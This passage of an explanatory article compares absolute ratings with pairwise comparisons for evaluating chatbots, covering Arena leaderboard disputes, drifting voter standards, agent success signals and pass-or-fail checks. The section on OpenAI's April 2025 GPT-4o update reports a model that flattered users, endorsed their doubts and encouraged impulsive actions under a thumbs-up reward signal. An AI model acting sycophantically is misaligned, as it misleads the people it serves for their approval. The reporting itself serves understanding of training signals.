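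A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require voters to like some versions much more than others. But even 11 points can matter, because that was the gap between third and tenth place in November 2026.

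Fresh votes remove the advantage due to luck, but not the advantage due to real differences in appeal. The remaining advantage is a problem if the version voters prefer isn't also better for other purposes. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena's operators said it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues think developers can overfit to the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI judges that test, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

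Another part of the dispute comes from different definitions of open models. Arena disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models, but they count another 29.7% for models with public weights but non-public training. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

LMArena (2025) now states that every developer may test several unreleased versions. It marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, which addresses the advantage due to luck. It still reports the test results of unreleased models only to their developers, although Singh and colleagues asked it to publish all of them.

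### A standard that rises over time

A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgement, so Arena's records also show how absolute judgements change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes both early and late in the period to compare directly. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

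Suppose a voter would rate two answers 6 and 4 out of 10 and accepts anything above 5. The voter picks the first answer. If the voter's standard later rises to 7, the absolute verdict changes because both answers now fail, but the first is still better. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. But in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points.

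Votes from the same internet address also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, so new voters don't fully explain the rise. Controlling for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts made little difference. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws, but the data can't separate the two. Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. By one estimate they became very slightly more lenient, in the same direction as the assimilation effect in the experiments on tones.

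A developer who combines labels from several years therefore mixes different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the test and using them to measure the drift. When they estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for 18 models fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. This correction uses absolute judgements of fixed items as a reference, much as a comparison uses the other answer.

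### Thumbs-up data and a flattering chatbot

The best-known failure involving absolute labels in a deployed chatbot happened in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

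OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

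Adding several new signals can cause harm even when adding any one of them would not. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.6, while each of three new signals scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If one new signal has a weight of 20% and the main signal has the other 80%, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.64. If all three new signals have a weight of 20% each, leaving 40% for the main signal, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70.

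OpenAI did not say that the thumbs data alone had caused the problem. It described the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It reported no test that removed only this signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the signal contributed.

The episode doesn't show that comparisons would have been safer either. OpenAI didn't say what its main signal was. Before the release, it also tested the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Its usual measures for such tests include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. If people like flattery, they may reward it whether they are rating one answer or comparing two.

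### What developers collect now

OpenAI describes training with a mixture of signals about whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Most of these questions are about a single answer. Checking an answer against a written standard resembles marking it with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or an AI applies one at a time. OpenAI doesn't say how it measures each quality or how much weight each one gets. Comparisons can also supply some of these signals. Meta and NVIDIA had earlier recorded how strongly annotators preferred one answer to another, alongside absolute safety labels or ratings.

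Arena's leaderboard for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, launched in June 2026 and uses absolute signals as well as preference votes. According to Arena, users can approve or disapprove of every turn, and their last verdict on a task determines whether it counts as a success. Another signal counts praise and complaints in the user's messages, and a third measures how well the agent responds to corrections. Comparing two agents would be awkward because the user would have to follow two long attempts at the same task.

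These signals can mislead if they leave out cases where the event they track did not occur. Until September 2026, Arena's score for responding to corrections counted only turns after a user had corrected the agent. Suppose users correct one agent 100 times in 1,000 turns and it complies 90 times, while another agent needs only two corrections in 1,000 turns and complies once. The first would score 90% and the second 50%, although the second made far fewer mistakes. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

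### Answers that a program can check

Absolute signals are most clearly better than comparisons when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or computer code that has tests. The program applies the same standard every time, so there are no strict or lenient raters to correct for. Its results also have a natural zero point, because an answer either passes or fails. Comparing two answers for correctness adds no information, because their individual results already determine which one won or whether they tied.

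Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and only one is correct. Eight checks label every attempt. The attempts form 28 pairs, but only seven include the correct answer. In the other 21, both answers are wrong, and a judge who has to pick a winner may reward the more persuasive one. If all eight attempts are wrong, comparisons still produce a ranking, whereas checking each attempt would reveal that none deserves a reward.

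A pass-or-fail check can't show which of eight wrong attempts came closest or distinguish a clear solution from a confusing one. A comparison or a rubric might do both. The check can also be wrong. Arena originally used simple rules to decide whether an agent's commands to a computer had failed. In October 2026 Arena reported that these rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had sometimes missed real errors. It replaced them with an AI judge, which considers more of the context but doesn't apply a fixed rule.
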